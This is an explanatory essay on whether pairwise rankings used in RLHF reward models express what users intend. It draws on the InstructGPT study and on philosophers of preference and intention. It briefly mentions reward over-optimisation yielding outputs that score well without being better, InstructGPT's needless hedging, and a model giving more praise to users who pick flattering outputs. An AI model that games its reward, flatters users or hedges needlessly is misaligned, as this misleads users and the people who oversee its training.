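# Can Pairwise Rankings of AI Outputs Express What People Intend?

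## How rankings of outputs train a model, and what they are said to capture

Leading AI chat models go through a stage of training in which people called annotators read two of a model's outputs for the same request, such as answers, summaries or plans, and mark the better one. Each judgement is called a pairwise comparison. Developers collect thousands of these comparisons and use them to adjust the model so that it produces more outputs like the ones annotators chose. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its developers have often described the resulting models as aligned with users' intentions.

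An intention is a commitment to an aim or plan that guides what a person does next, whereas a taste is a liking that need not serve any purpose. A choice between two outputs could come from either. How much of an intention a model could learn from such choices depends partly on how it is trained.

### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose a tenant asks a model to write an email to her landlord about a broken boiler, and the model produces two drafts. Draft A is three sentences long: the boiler stopped on Monday, there is no hot water, please send someone by Friday. Draft B opens with good wishes and an apology for the trouble, and first mentions the boiler in the second paragraph. An annotator reads the request and both drafts and picks A. The resulting training example consists of the request, the chosen draft and the rejected draft.

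Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict such choices. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that turns a request and an output into a single number. At first these scores mean nothing. To fit them to the annotators' choices, developers need an assumption about how scores and choices relate, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every output a hidden score *r* and makes the chance of preferring one output depend only on the difference between two scores:

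$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two drafts have equal scores, the formula predicts that annotators will split evenly between them. If draft A scores 1 point higher than draft B, it predicts that annotators will prefer A 73% of the time. A 2-point lead raises this to 88%, and a 3-point lead to 95%.

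Training needs a measure of how badly the scores fit a choice, called the loss. For one comparison it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the annotator actually made:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

With A ahead by 1 point, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average loss, and an unexpected choice has a larger effect. In this example, the gradient on the score difference has a magnitude of 0.27 for the expected choice and 0.73 for the unexpected one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Economists call the same formula the binary logit, a model of how people choose between two options. *A Survey of Reinforcement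 Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the fitted scores approximate people's preferences and that the true reward behind them remains unobserved.

Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 100 points to every score would change no prediction, and a score of 2 is neither good nor bad by itself. The formula also places all outputs for a request on a single scale. If A scores 1 point above B, and B scores 1 point above C, the formula predicts that annotators will prefer A to C 88% of the time, whatever they had in mind when they compared each pair.

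In the last step, the language model writes outputs for new requests, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. No person looks at these outputs during training. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point, because optimising too hard for the score can produce outputs that score well but are no better. Some developers use direct preference optimisation instead, which trains the language model on the chosen and rejected outputs without a separate reward model.

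### The InstructGPT study

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of this process that later developers took as their starting point, which OpenAI used to produce a set of models called InstructGPT. The researchers began with GPT-3, which had learned only to predict the next word of a text and often continued a request instead of answering it. They used a screening test to select about 40 contractors as annotators. The training used about 13,000 requests with human-written example answers, then about 33,000 with ranked outputs for the reward model, then 31,000 with no human labels for the reinforcement learning.

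To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between 4 and 9 outputs at once. A ranking of 4 outputs yields 6 pairs, and a ranking of 9 yields 36. The pairs from one ranking are far from independent, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one pool, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They therefore processed all the pairs from one request together. The interface encouraged annotators to mark outputs of similar quality as ties, but the researchers dropped the ties before training the reward model.

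Annotators from the training team agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, which had produced no training data and taken no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50%. The researchers called these rates quite high and noted that researchers on an earlier summarisation project had agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of the annotators who had trained them with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of annotators they had no data from with 69.6% accuracy, which is about as well as a fellow annotator would do.

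Annotators preferred outputs of the biggest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had some worked examples in its prompt. They also preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When annotators answered yes-or-no questions about individual outputs, they found that the InstructGPT models more often attempted the right task and respected explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs. On tasks where the output should have contained only information from the input, the InstructGPT models' outputs included invented information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. The InstructGPT models also seemed to follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, though both were rare in the training data. The researchers supported this last finding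 with examples, not measurements.

The 85% figure compares the finished model with GPT-3, so it includes whatever the model gained from the human-written answers as well as from the rankings, and those answers alone had already shifted annotators' preferences considerably. The figure also measures annotators' preferences, which the researchers had trained the model to satisfy. The yes-or-no questions seem to be stronger evidence about intentions, since users state a two-paragraph limit in the request and anyone can count paragraphs. However, these questions test only the part of an intention that the user wrote down, and the models still did worse when a request contained several constraints at once.

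One of the reported mistakes may show how annotators' preference ends up in the model. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that such hedging arose partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows.

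### Where developers use comparisons now

Comparisons play a smaller part in training than they did in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook by a researcher who has trained many openly released models, divides current practice into training on example conversations, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million preference pairs. Most of the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, used checkable problems, and reward models trained on preferences were added at the end for general requests. Training recipes in 2026 vary a good deal, and the leading companies do not publish theirs in full.

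Developers who train on preferences still use much the same form of data. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert says that almost everyone uses pairwise rankings reduced to a chosen and a rejected output. He also shows an example of ChatGPT showing users two answers side by side to choose between. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) still trains its reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss. It also describes preference data as noisy and often based on the judgements of AI models, so the "annotator" behind a label may not be a person.

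Pairwise comparisons are also sold as a way to evaluate models. Arena is a public website where people put a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better output. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major AI company uses Arena's leaderboard and that its paid evaluation service had reached 100 million dollars in annualised revenue. Arena (2026) counted more than 82 million votes. In July 2026 Arena added a leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as human preference, which suggests that the company does not consider votes alone a sufficient measure of accuracy.

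### What the rankings are said to capture

Ouyang and colleagues say in their introduction that they aim to train models to act in accordance with "the user's intention", including implicit intentions, such as wanting a true answer. In the next paragraph, they write that their procedure aligns GPT-3 to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and themselves. Both statements can be true only if the annotators' preferences were a good guide to the users' intentions.

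Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to infer what the user wanted and to skip requests where the task was very unclear. The instructions for the final evaluation tell annotators to favour outputs that answer the question the user meant to ask, even if the user put it badly. For borderline cases, the same instructions tell annotators to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant helping them with the task. This test puts annotators in the user's place, but it also lets them choose by their own preferences. The researchers acknowledged that annotators who have only the text of a request may misjudge what the user intended.

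They had taken the aim from an earlier research proposal, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which asked how to create agents that behave as a user intends. It split the task into learning from the user's feedback what to achieve, then using reinforcement learning to find out how. The first part rested on a stated assumption: "We can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy." In support, Leike, Krueger and colleagues argued that most people manage to learn what others intend, and that, with enough labelled examples, machine learning had already learned concepts nobody can define precisely, such as the visual difference between a cat and a dog. Some intentions may have no precise definition either, in which case learning them from data may be the only way to specify them. They also assumed that for many tasks people find it easier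 to judge a result than to produce it, just as the tenant may recognize a good letter even if she is a poor writer of them.

Leike and colleagues also argued that a suitable reward function must exist, because if any aligned behaviour is possible, some reward function makes that behaviour the best. This seems right, but it doesn't show that a given kind of feedback would lead anyone to that function. They presented their proposal as a research direction that might fail, and set aside the question of whose preferences should count.

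The comparison with cats and dogs is less reassuring for rankings than for labelled photographs. Someone who labels a photograph "cat" names the concept the model should learn, while an annotator who picks draft A does not state an intention. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that preference labels are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are, because annotators work under instructions, time pressure and possible ambiguity, and reasonable annotators may disagree. The assumption could still hold, since people do infer each other's intentions from choices, and many choices may reveal what one does not. But Leike and colleagues had in mind user feedback in any of several forms, including demonstrations and scores. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings by hired annotators, a narrower case that the assumption does not automatically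 cover.

Practitioners do not always describe what preference training does in terms of intentions. Lambert writes that it is largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, although he rejects the idea that its effects are merely superficial.

The tenant may want the boiler repaired by Friday, a dated record for a dispute over rent, or good relations with a landlord who could decline to renew her lease. In the last case, draft B might have suited her better. The training data record only that an annotator chose A. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry loss uses that label without any record of which considerations decided it or how much each one weighed, so the reward model has to infer them from patterns in similar examples. It is therefore an open question whether such a choice is evidence of what people intend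 or only of what they like, whether a large set of choices could single out one intention among the many that would fit, and whether a model trained on them would follow it.

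## Taste, judgement and intention

Whether a choice between two outputs is evidence of an intention depends partly on what the person choosing takes "better" to mean. Suppose a researcher gives a chat model her draft grant application and asks for a blunt verdict. Output A is warm and polished. It opens with praise for the topic, then suggests smoother wording for two paragraphs. Output B is two sentences telling her that the budget is missing and the application is not ready to send. An annotator has to mark one as better.

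### Four meanings of "prefer"

In *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, the philosopher of economics Hausman (2012) distinguishes four things that people mean by "prefer". An enjoyment comparison concerns what gives someone more pleasure, as when Hausman's dog prefers ground beef to dry dog food. A comparative evaluation is a judgement that one thing is better than another in some respect. When Margaret Thatcher expressed a preference for a policy, she was saying that it was superior, not that she enjoyed it more. Favouring means giving someone an advantage, as when people say that affirmative action involves racial preferences. Whoever applies such a policy need not like the people it favours or judge them superior. A choice ranking concerns only what someone chooses, as when a waiter asks whether Jill would prefer the soup or the salad. Hausman thinks that some economists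 have been wrong to try to use this last sense for all preferences.

Taste corresponds to comparisons of enjoyment, and judgement to comparative evaluations, which can be partial or total. Thatcher, for example, might have objected to government health care on ideological grounds but favoured strengthening the National Health Service on political ones. Each of these evaluations is partial because it applies a single criterion. To reach a total evaluation, she would have had to decide how much each consideration counted. Hausman notes that this takes more thought than comparing enjoyments and leaves more room for mistakes.

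Hausman (2023) explains in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* that a total evaluation takes in everything the person considers relevant but need not be careful. Parts of it may rest on a whim, and she may abandon the whole ranking when she thinks again. Everyday preferences are often not total, because people leave out things that also affect what they do, such as moral commitments.

An annotator who takes "which output is better?" at face value gives a comparative evaluation. The question does not specify in what respect the output should be better, so his evaluation may be partial, or he may simply pick the output he enjoyed reading more. He is favouring some outputs if he applies a guideline that gives them an advantage, such as a rule to mark down any output without a greeting, whatever he thinks of greetings himself. In every case, the dataset records a choice ranking.

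Developers can influence which of these they get by how they word the question. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that different questions give annotators different roles. Annotators asked "Which best fits company policy?" are being invited to extend the designers' own judgement to new cases. Those asked whether an output is true, given what they know, are being asked for independent evidence. Those asked whether the system should be able to produce an output at all are being given some authority over its behaviour. The InstructGPT instructions told annotators to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that an annotator who reads this will probably not know whether to apply company policy, the community's standards or their own, and suggests that such confusion may partly explain why annotators often disagree, which is plausible but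 untested.

A user's aim seems to fit best with the view that annotators' job is to give evidence, since the aim is a fact about a person that an annotator can get right or wrong. If annotators only extend the designers' judgement, the user's aim matters only as far as the designers care about it.

Annotators can choose differently even when they judge by a single criterion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. In the grant example, someone looking for emotional support would probably pick A and someone looking for something to act on would probably pick B, though they might not disagree about the outputs. Ghafouri and colleagues also draw on decades of survey research to argue that some answers express no preference,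 because people who have no opinion still answer when asked. Other answers express a real preference, but one that the annotator forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind and that might be different tomorrow. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one output is clearly better.

What someone prefers can also depend on what she intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person choosing between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks, whose preference will depend on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Because of this dependence, rankings may be evidence about intentions. If she picks the wood, it is more likely that she wants to keep warm, though she may still want to make a sculpture.

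### What an intention does

Michael Bratman, the philosopher who did most to develop the idea of intentions as plans, starts by asking why people form intentions about the future. His *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives two reasons. Deliberation takes time, which people often lack when they have to act, and they need to coordinate their activities with each other and with their own later plans.

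His main example is an intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. Forming it settles whether he is going but raises the problem of how to get to the airport. The afternoon limousine would solve it, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules out the limousine. That leaves a cab and a bus, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost. If he decides on a cab at six, then at six he will normally at least try to take one.

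An intention also persists. Suppose someone decides to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert, then finds on arriving that the tickets cost more than she expected. Reconsidering would take time and might upset her other plans. Bratman argues that it can be reasonable for her to go in, even if she would have chosen the concert had she reconsidered.

A liking has none of these features. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) points out that he can rationally want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, even though he knows he cannot do both, but that it would be irrational for him to intend both.

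Suppose the researcher has decided to submit her application by Friday and has stopped asking herself whether to apply. Her decision gives her a reason to look for anything that could get the application rejected, so she asks for a blunt verdict. The decision also rules out spending Thursday at the beach, and she would normally stick to it even after an unkind review. Her liking for warm, polished prose doesn't settle what she will do or require her to work out how to do it, and she can like curt prose too.

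An overall judgement is closer to an intention than a liking is, but a person can form an intention without making such a judgement. Bratman notes that people sometimes settle on one of several conflicting options that attract them equally. If the researcher sees no reason to prefer either of two funders and picks one, she intends to apply to that one, but no ranking she gave beforehand would have revealed which she would pick.

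An intention also sets a standard of success. Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that when someone fails to do what she intended, and not because of a mistaken belief, "the mistake is not one of judgment but of performance" (quoted in Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, 2009). If the researcher enjoys output A and then submits without a budget, something has gone wrong by her own standard, even though her enjoyment was real.

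Some philosophers doubt that intentions have to be compatible with one another. Bratman describes a man playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The man knows that he can hit either target but not both, because the machines shut down if both are about to be hit. Trying for both is still sensible, since it raises his chance of hitting one. If he hits the first target, he hits it intentionally, which suggests that he intended to hit it and, by symmetry, that he intended to hit the second as well. Bratman avoids this result by denying that people must intend everything they do intentionally. Hugh McCann replied that the man does intend to hit both, and that other considerations can outweigh the demand for consistency. Even on McCann's view, people have some reason to make their intentions compatible, which they don't have for their likings.

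### If intentions are desires and beliefs

Other philosophers think that desires and beliefs can do all of this without a separate state of intending. According to the University of Notre Dame's notes on the paper, Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" explained intentional action by a "primary reason", which combines a favourable attitude towards a kind of action with a belief that one's action is of that kind. If a man turns on a light because he wants to, and thereby alerts a burglar he had no wish to alert, only turning on the light is intentional. Davidson later recognised that this account left out people who intend to do something but have not begun, such as someone who intends to review a book she has not yet opened.

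Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, offers a version that covers the future too. On this account, three conditions are enough for a person to intend an outcome:

1. She desires the outcome.
2. She believes that a certain situation will arise, and that some behaviour of hers in that situation would make the outcome more likely.
3. If she believed that the situation had arisen, the desire and the belief would move her to start acting, with no further practical reasoning.

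The researcher's motivation to act is the strength of her desire multiplied by how much she expects the behaviour to raise the chance of satisfying it. She wants the grant, believes that fixing faults before Friday would improve her chances, and will start fixing them as soon as she learns what they are. If Sinhababu is right, her intention consists only of this.

Bratman objected that even a person's strongest desire may leave open what to do. Someone who most wants to go to the library at noon might still seriously consider a concert. Sinhababu replies that this shows only that a desire is not enough on its own, and that a desire controls conduct once it has combined with a belief about means and is ready to cause action. He explains reasoning about means by how desires direct attention. For example, someone who wants to reach the library starts to notice buses. He argues that beliefs about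 the future explain why people seldom form incompatible intentions. A man who believes he will be in the library at noon cannot seriously plan to be elsewhere, just as he cannot intend to issue a papal bull at noon if he believes he won't be Pope.

Sinhababu argues that the persistence of intentions needs little explanation, since people do not constantly reconsider their beliefs either. People also sometimes abandon intentions without learning anything new. Susie intends to leave Robert and knows exactly how he will plead with her, but she changes her mind when she sees and hears him, because vivid sensations strengthen desires.

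Sinhababu's account seems to fit Susie's case well. It answers Bratman less completely on persistence, because Bratman's claim was partly about when it is *reasonable* to stick to a plan, and Sinhababu offers no theory of what makes action rational. Philosophers still disagree about which side is right.

Whether Sinhababu or Bratman is right, showing what a person intends would require combining a ranking with information about what she believes or plans. If Sinhababu is right, liking and intending both involve desire, so a ranking that revealed what someone desires would reveal part of what she intends, but it would leave out her beliefs. Two researchers might want the same grant equally, but if one believes that reviewers reject applications for missing documents and the other believes that they reward good writing, they will intend to do different things this week and want different feedback.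 If Bratman is right, a ranking would also have to show which desires the person had committed herself to acting on.

The desire-belief account also allows an annotator who clicks on A because he liked it more to have an intention, which is to pick the text he enjoyed more. But that intention is about his own task and differs from the researcher's intention for her application.

### One act, several intentions

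Someone can know that a choice was intentional without knowing what the person intended by it. In *Intention* (2nd ed., 1963), Anscombe imagines a man working a pump that supplies a house with poisoned water. He is moving his arm, pumping water, filling the house's water supply and poisoning the people who live there. All of these descriptions are true, but what he is doing may be intentional under some of them and not others. *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching page from God and the Good Life, gives the example of a man who knows that he is sawing a plank but not that the plank belongs to Smith. His sawing is intentional under the description "sawing a plank" but not under "sawing Smith's plank".

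Anscombe's method for finding the intention is to ask "Why?" repeatedly. Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives the example of a man who is moving his arm up and down because he is pumping water, and pumping water because he is replenishing the house water supply. Each answer describes the same action more broadly, and the series shows how the descriptions fit together. One man at the pump might go on to give the poisoning as his purpose, while another who knows about the poison but is only doing his paid job would not, and an observer could not tell them apart by watching them pump.

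The researcher's request works in the same way. She is asking for a blunt verdict to find out what is wrong with the application. She may want to know this so that she can fix it by Friday, justify waiting for the next round, or show a colleague that he should have written the budget. B might be the better output for each of these purposes, so ranking B first would not show which of them she had. The annotator's click on B also has several true descriptions: he is choosing the shorter text, choosing the one that mentions the budget, and perhaps helping a stranger win a grant. He might give any of these as his reason, but nobody asks him "Why?" in a pairwise comparison.

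### What a model could be aligned with

An intention is only one of the things developers might want a model to follow. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, notes that writers on AI have described the goal in similar-sounding terms that differ in meaning. Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 of the purpose "which we really desire", the Asilomar AI Principles refer to human values, and Leike and colleagues, in the proposal that InstructGPT drew on, refer to the user's intentions. Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets. The middle column of this table applies them to the grant application.

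| Target: the model does... | In the grant example, it might... | Gabriel's main reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions: what the user tells it to do | write "Not ready" and stop | Literal obedience can defeat the user's purpose, as King Midas found when everything he touched turned to gold |
| Expressed intentions: what she intends it to do | look for whatever would sink the application | Intentions can be irrational, misinformed or harmful, and people may have none for situations they did not foresee |
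| Revealed preferences: what her behaviour suggests she prefers | give more praise, if she usually picks flattering outputs | People choose things that harm themselves or others, and people who have had little may learn to want little |
| Informed preferences: what she would want if she were rational and informed | mention the budget even if she had asked only about style | Developers would have to correct the preferences they observe, and a rational, informed person may still have harmful aims |
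| Interests: what is objectively best for her | advise her to skip this round if she is exhausted | Something may be in a person's interest without her being entitled to it, such as the proceeds of theft |
| Values: what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines this | decline to polish a claim that it has good reason to think false | People disagree about values, and someone has to decide whose beliefs count |

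Gabriel separates these targets because a model could hit one and miss another. He still sees them as related, since a model may need to understand preferences and values to follow an intention, most obviously when a user tells it to do what is best for everyone. He ends up favouring alignment with values because principles can combine the other targets, for example by letting users direct a model freely as long as nobody else comes to harm.

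Of the targets on Gabriel's list, pairwise comparisons come closest to revealed preferences, but the match is only approximate. Gabriel has in mind a model that observes what people do in ordinary life, whereas an annotator compares outputs because a developer has asked him to, and the outputs usually respond to someone else's request. If the developer asks which output does what the user intended, the annotator's ranking expresses an opinion about the user's intention, and that opinion may be correct. If the developer asks only which output is better, the ranking may express only the annotator's own preference, which Gabriel lists as a different target from intention.

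### How either output could come first

An annotator could put A or B first out of taste, overall judgement or a reading of what the researcher wants.

Taste is the simplest case. One annotator picks A because they enjoy kind, flowing prose, while another picks B because they find compliments from a chatbot tiresome. Neither has thought about the grant, and each would probably prefer the same style if the user had asked for a recipe.

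An annotator who weighs everything he considers relevant might pick B because a missing budget matters more than tone. But he might pick A if he believes that this funder collects budgets on a separate form. If he is wrong, his ranking is the reverse of the one he would have given with the right information, even though he cares about the same things. Hausman stresses that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, so nobody can infer a person's preferences from his choices without knowing what he believed.

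An annotator trying to work out the researcher's aim has the word "blunt" to go on. Most obviously, it means she wants to hear about the worst problem first, and B gives her that. But if the draft contains notes such as "budget to follow", she presumably knows that the budget is missing and wants an opinion on the rest. The annotator might then pick A, which at least discusses the text, though not in the tone she asked for. In that case A could be the better guide to her aim, and an annotator who picked B after a quick look would have misread her.

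These six routes lead to only two possible labels, and a reward model receives only the label. More comparisons could distinguish some of the routes. Suppose the model produced output C, as warm as A but clear about the missing budget. An annotator who had picked B because of the budget would probably prefer C to A, while one who had picked B because he dislikes compliments might see little difference between them. But output C would not distinguish an annotator who judged for himself that the budget mattered most from one who thought the researcher would want to know about it, because both would choose C over A.

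### Evidence, determination and transmission

The claim that rankings can express what a user intends combines three claims, and each could be true without the others.

The first is that a ranking is evidence of an intention. A choice is evidence for one intention over another if people are more likely to make it when they have the first than when they have the second. Suppose users rank the outputs themselves, and that those who want to find faults pick B 80% of the time, while those who want encouragement pick it 40% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how the inference works:

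$$\frac{P(\text{faults}\mid B)}{P(\text{encouragement}\mid B)} = \frac{0.8}{0.4}\times\frac{P(\text{faults})}{P(\text{encouragement})}$$

Seeing a user pick B doubles the odds that she wants faults found. If users chose only by a taste for short answers, unrelated to their aims, both groups would pick B equally often, and the choice would not change the odds. So a ranking can be evidence of intention, though not conclusive evidence, and its strength depends on how much intentions affect choices. When someone else does the ranking, the user's intention can affect the choice only through what that person knows about it.

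Whether a whole set of rankings determines an intention, ruling out all others, is a separate question. Users who want to fix the application by Friday and users who want an excuse to postpone it might both pick B 80% of the time. The first number in the formula would then be 0.8 divided by 0.8, or 1, so a million more comparisons of the same kind would not change the odds between those two aims. Comparing a list of quick repairs with a paragraph on why it is too late might change them. Whether developers can always find such a comparison is partly a mathematical question. If the rankings come from many users, those users also may not share an intention that the rankings could determine.

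The last question, transmission, is whether a model trained on the rankings comes to follow the intention. It might not, even if the rankings determined one. A model trained on many choices like B could learn to be curt and still overlook missing budgets. But a language model is trained on a great deal of text before anyone ranks its outputs, and it may already have learned what people usually want when they ask for a blunt verdict. A modest number of rankings might then be enough to make it act on what it learned, even if the same rankings would have fitted several other intentions equally well.

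## The critique of revealed preference

Economists' best-known method for inferring what people want from what they choose is revealed preference theory, which Paul Samuelson began in 1938. Much the same reasoning supports training language models on rankings. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that most did not define values and used preferences as a stand-in, a habit they trace to revealed preference theory. This habit may be less common overall than in their sample, because they collected the sample by following citations to four well-known papers, including the InstructGPT paper, that are largely about learning from human preferences.

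### From choices to wants

Samuelson wanted to explain what consumers buy without mentioning utility, which nobody could observe. *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental* (Guala, 2019) quotes his aim as "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis". He assumed instead that a shopper who picks x when she could have had y does not pick y on another occasion when she could have had x. Economists call this restriction on behaviour the weak axiom of revealed preference.

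*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) describes what followed. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker added restrictions that recovered everything the older utility theory implied about demand. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite record of choices. Economists now fit such functions to observed choices and use them to predict other choices. Developers do something very similar when they fit a reward model to comparisons and use it to score new outputs.

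Getting from a record of choices to what someone wants takes three claims:

1. Her choices are consistent.
2. If her choices are consistent, a single ranking of the options can represent them.
3. That ranking is what she wants.

The claim about representation is a theorem. As Hausman explains, it applies to preferences that are complete and transitive. A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever she prefers x to y and y to z, she also prefers x to z. If her preferences also meet some technical conditions, a utility function can represent them, and only the order of its numbers matters. A reward model's scores contain slightly more information, because the Bradley–Terry formula turns the share of annotators who chose an output into a distance between scores. But a function that fits someone's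 choices may only summarize them, and the theorem does not settle whether it also describes anything she cares about.

### Whether choices are consistent

People's choices are sometimes inconsistent even when they compare only two things at a time. Guala gives the example of someone choosing between three cars:

| | Comfort | Speed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | X | Z | Y |
| Middle | Y | X | Z |
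| Worst | Z | Y | X |

Weighing comfort against speed and price is hard, so the buyer picks whichever of two cars is better on more of the three. Car X beats car Y on comfort and speed, Y beats car Z on comfort and price, and Z beats X on speed and price. He therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and no ranking can represent these preferences.

Annotators who have to weigh helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness could easily prefer output A to B, B to C, and C to A. If they all did, and equally many of them compared each pair, the Bradley–Terry model would give the three outputs equal scores and predict an even split on every pair, even though the annotators had been unanimous each time. InstructGPT's annotators ranked several outputs at once, which rules out such cycles within one annotator's list but doesn't show that the annotators had resolved the conflict between criteria.

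The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen had a more basic objection. Suppose one apple is left in the bowl at a dinner. A guest wants it but leaves it to avoid looking greedy. If there had been two, he would have taken one. So he chooses nothing over an apple in one case and an apple over nothing in the other, which breaks the weak axiom. But as Osmani explains in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, the guest has the same aims in both cases and serves them equally well. His choice depends on the options available for a good reason. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) concluded that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

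An obvious reply is to describe the options more finely. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different acts, so the guest never reversed himself. Hausman treats a similar case in much the same way, that of someone who prefers bread to cereal at breakfast only when there is butter. But this reply requires deciding which differences count. If every change of circumstances created a new option, nobody would face the same option twice, so no choices could be inconsistent and past choices would predict nothing. Only someone who knows why the guest held back can be confident that the number of apples matters and the colour of the bowl does not, so the reply preserves consistency by using the outside information that Sen thought necessary.

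### Whether the ranking is what the person wants

Even a perfectly consistent person may choose for reasons other than her own good. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, note that Sen's critique of rational choice theory in *Rational Fools* (1977) depends on distinguishing between narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment as motives. Suppose a woman gives up her Saturday to help a neighbour move house. If his distress upsets her and helping makes her feel better, she acts from sympathy, and her own welfare still explains her choice. If she would have been happier at home, even allowing for the guilt of staying, but goes because she promised, she acts from commitment.

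Someone watching a woman carry boxes for her neighbour could not tell whether she was keeping a promise or acting from sympathy. But if he rang to say he no longer needed her, a woman keeping a promise might be relieved, while one acting from sympathy might still worry about how he was coping.

Hausman thinks Sen was wrong to say that economists commonly equate preference with being better off. Abigail may prefer that the Republicans win the Senate while correctly believing that the result will not affect her interests. Hausman treats a preference as a total comparative evaluation, so the woman's promise has already influenced her ranking. This makes it easier to defend the claim that people choose what they prefer. It also makes a ranking less informative about motives, because welfare, sympathy and duty all influence it and an observer sees only the ranking.

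Osmani adds that, for Sen, people can rank their own preferences. Someone who always picks flattering answers may wish he preferred frank ones. A record of his choices would show his liking for flattery but not this wish.

Another problem is that choices also depend on beliefs. Guala imagines two men eating at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent is there because he likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Vesuvio but mistakenly thinks it is closed. They make the same choice but have opposite preferences. An economist could infer Tony's preference from his behaviour if she knew his beliefs, or his beliefs if she knew his preference, but she couldn't infer either from his behaviour alone. This is the standard objection to identifying preferences with choices, and Hausman has pressed it for years.

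He also points out that people have preferences about things they never get to choose. A voter decides how to mark her ballot but not who wins, yet her preference about who wins explains her vote. Her past votes help predict her choice between two new candidates only if they are evidence of what she thinks of those candidates' policies and personalities.

### Thoma, Guala and Angner

The philosopher Johanna Thoma accepts that beliefs matter but thinks revealed preference theory can accommodate them. She argues in *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) that economists need beliefs only to describe the options. Tony believed Vesuvio was unavailable, so an economist should not model him as having turned it down. Beck sets out Thoma's two conditions for describing the options. The description must match what the person believes, and it must include any feature that would change the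 person's choice if they believed it was present or absent. Once the options are described correctly, "she prefers a to b" means only that she does or would choose a over b. Economists can then use the theory without committing to a view about psychology.

Thoma has also argued that the preferences in decision theory are too fine-grained to be mental states. Someone drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To be consistent, her preferences would have to rank options such as coffee on a day without a meeting and tea on a day with one. People do not usually seem to form such rankings before choosing a drink.

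Hausman has several answers:

- If the options include beliefs, Tony and Vincent no longer make the same choice, and nobody can tell what either of them chose by watching.
- Finding out what people believe already requires assumptions about what they want. Even to take Amy's word for what she believes, one must assume that she is trying to tell the truth.
- What someone *would* choose is a prediction. For it to be true of her now, she must be disposed to choose a over b if she believed that she faced that choice, and Hausman counts such a disposition as a mental preference.
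- Choices are no more finely divided than desires. The tea drinker might also choose tea on a calm day because she has a sore throat, and a record of her earlier choices would not have predicted it.

Beck objects to the condition about features that would change a choice. He argues that these are the features the person's motives respond to, so an economist who lists them is implicitly using information about motives. Thoma could perhaps reply that the economist can find these features by varying one thing at a time and seeing whether the choice changes, without asking why they matter. That might be enough to predict choices, but understanding what the person was trying to achieve requires knowing why those features matter.

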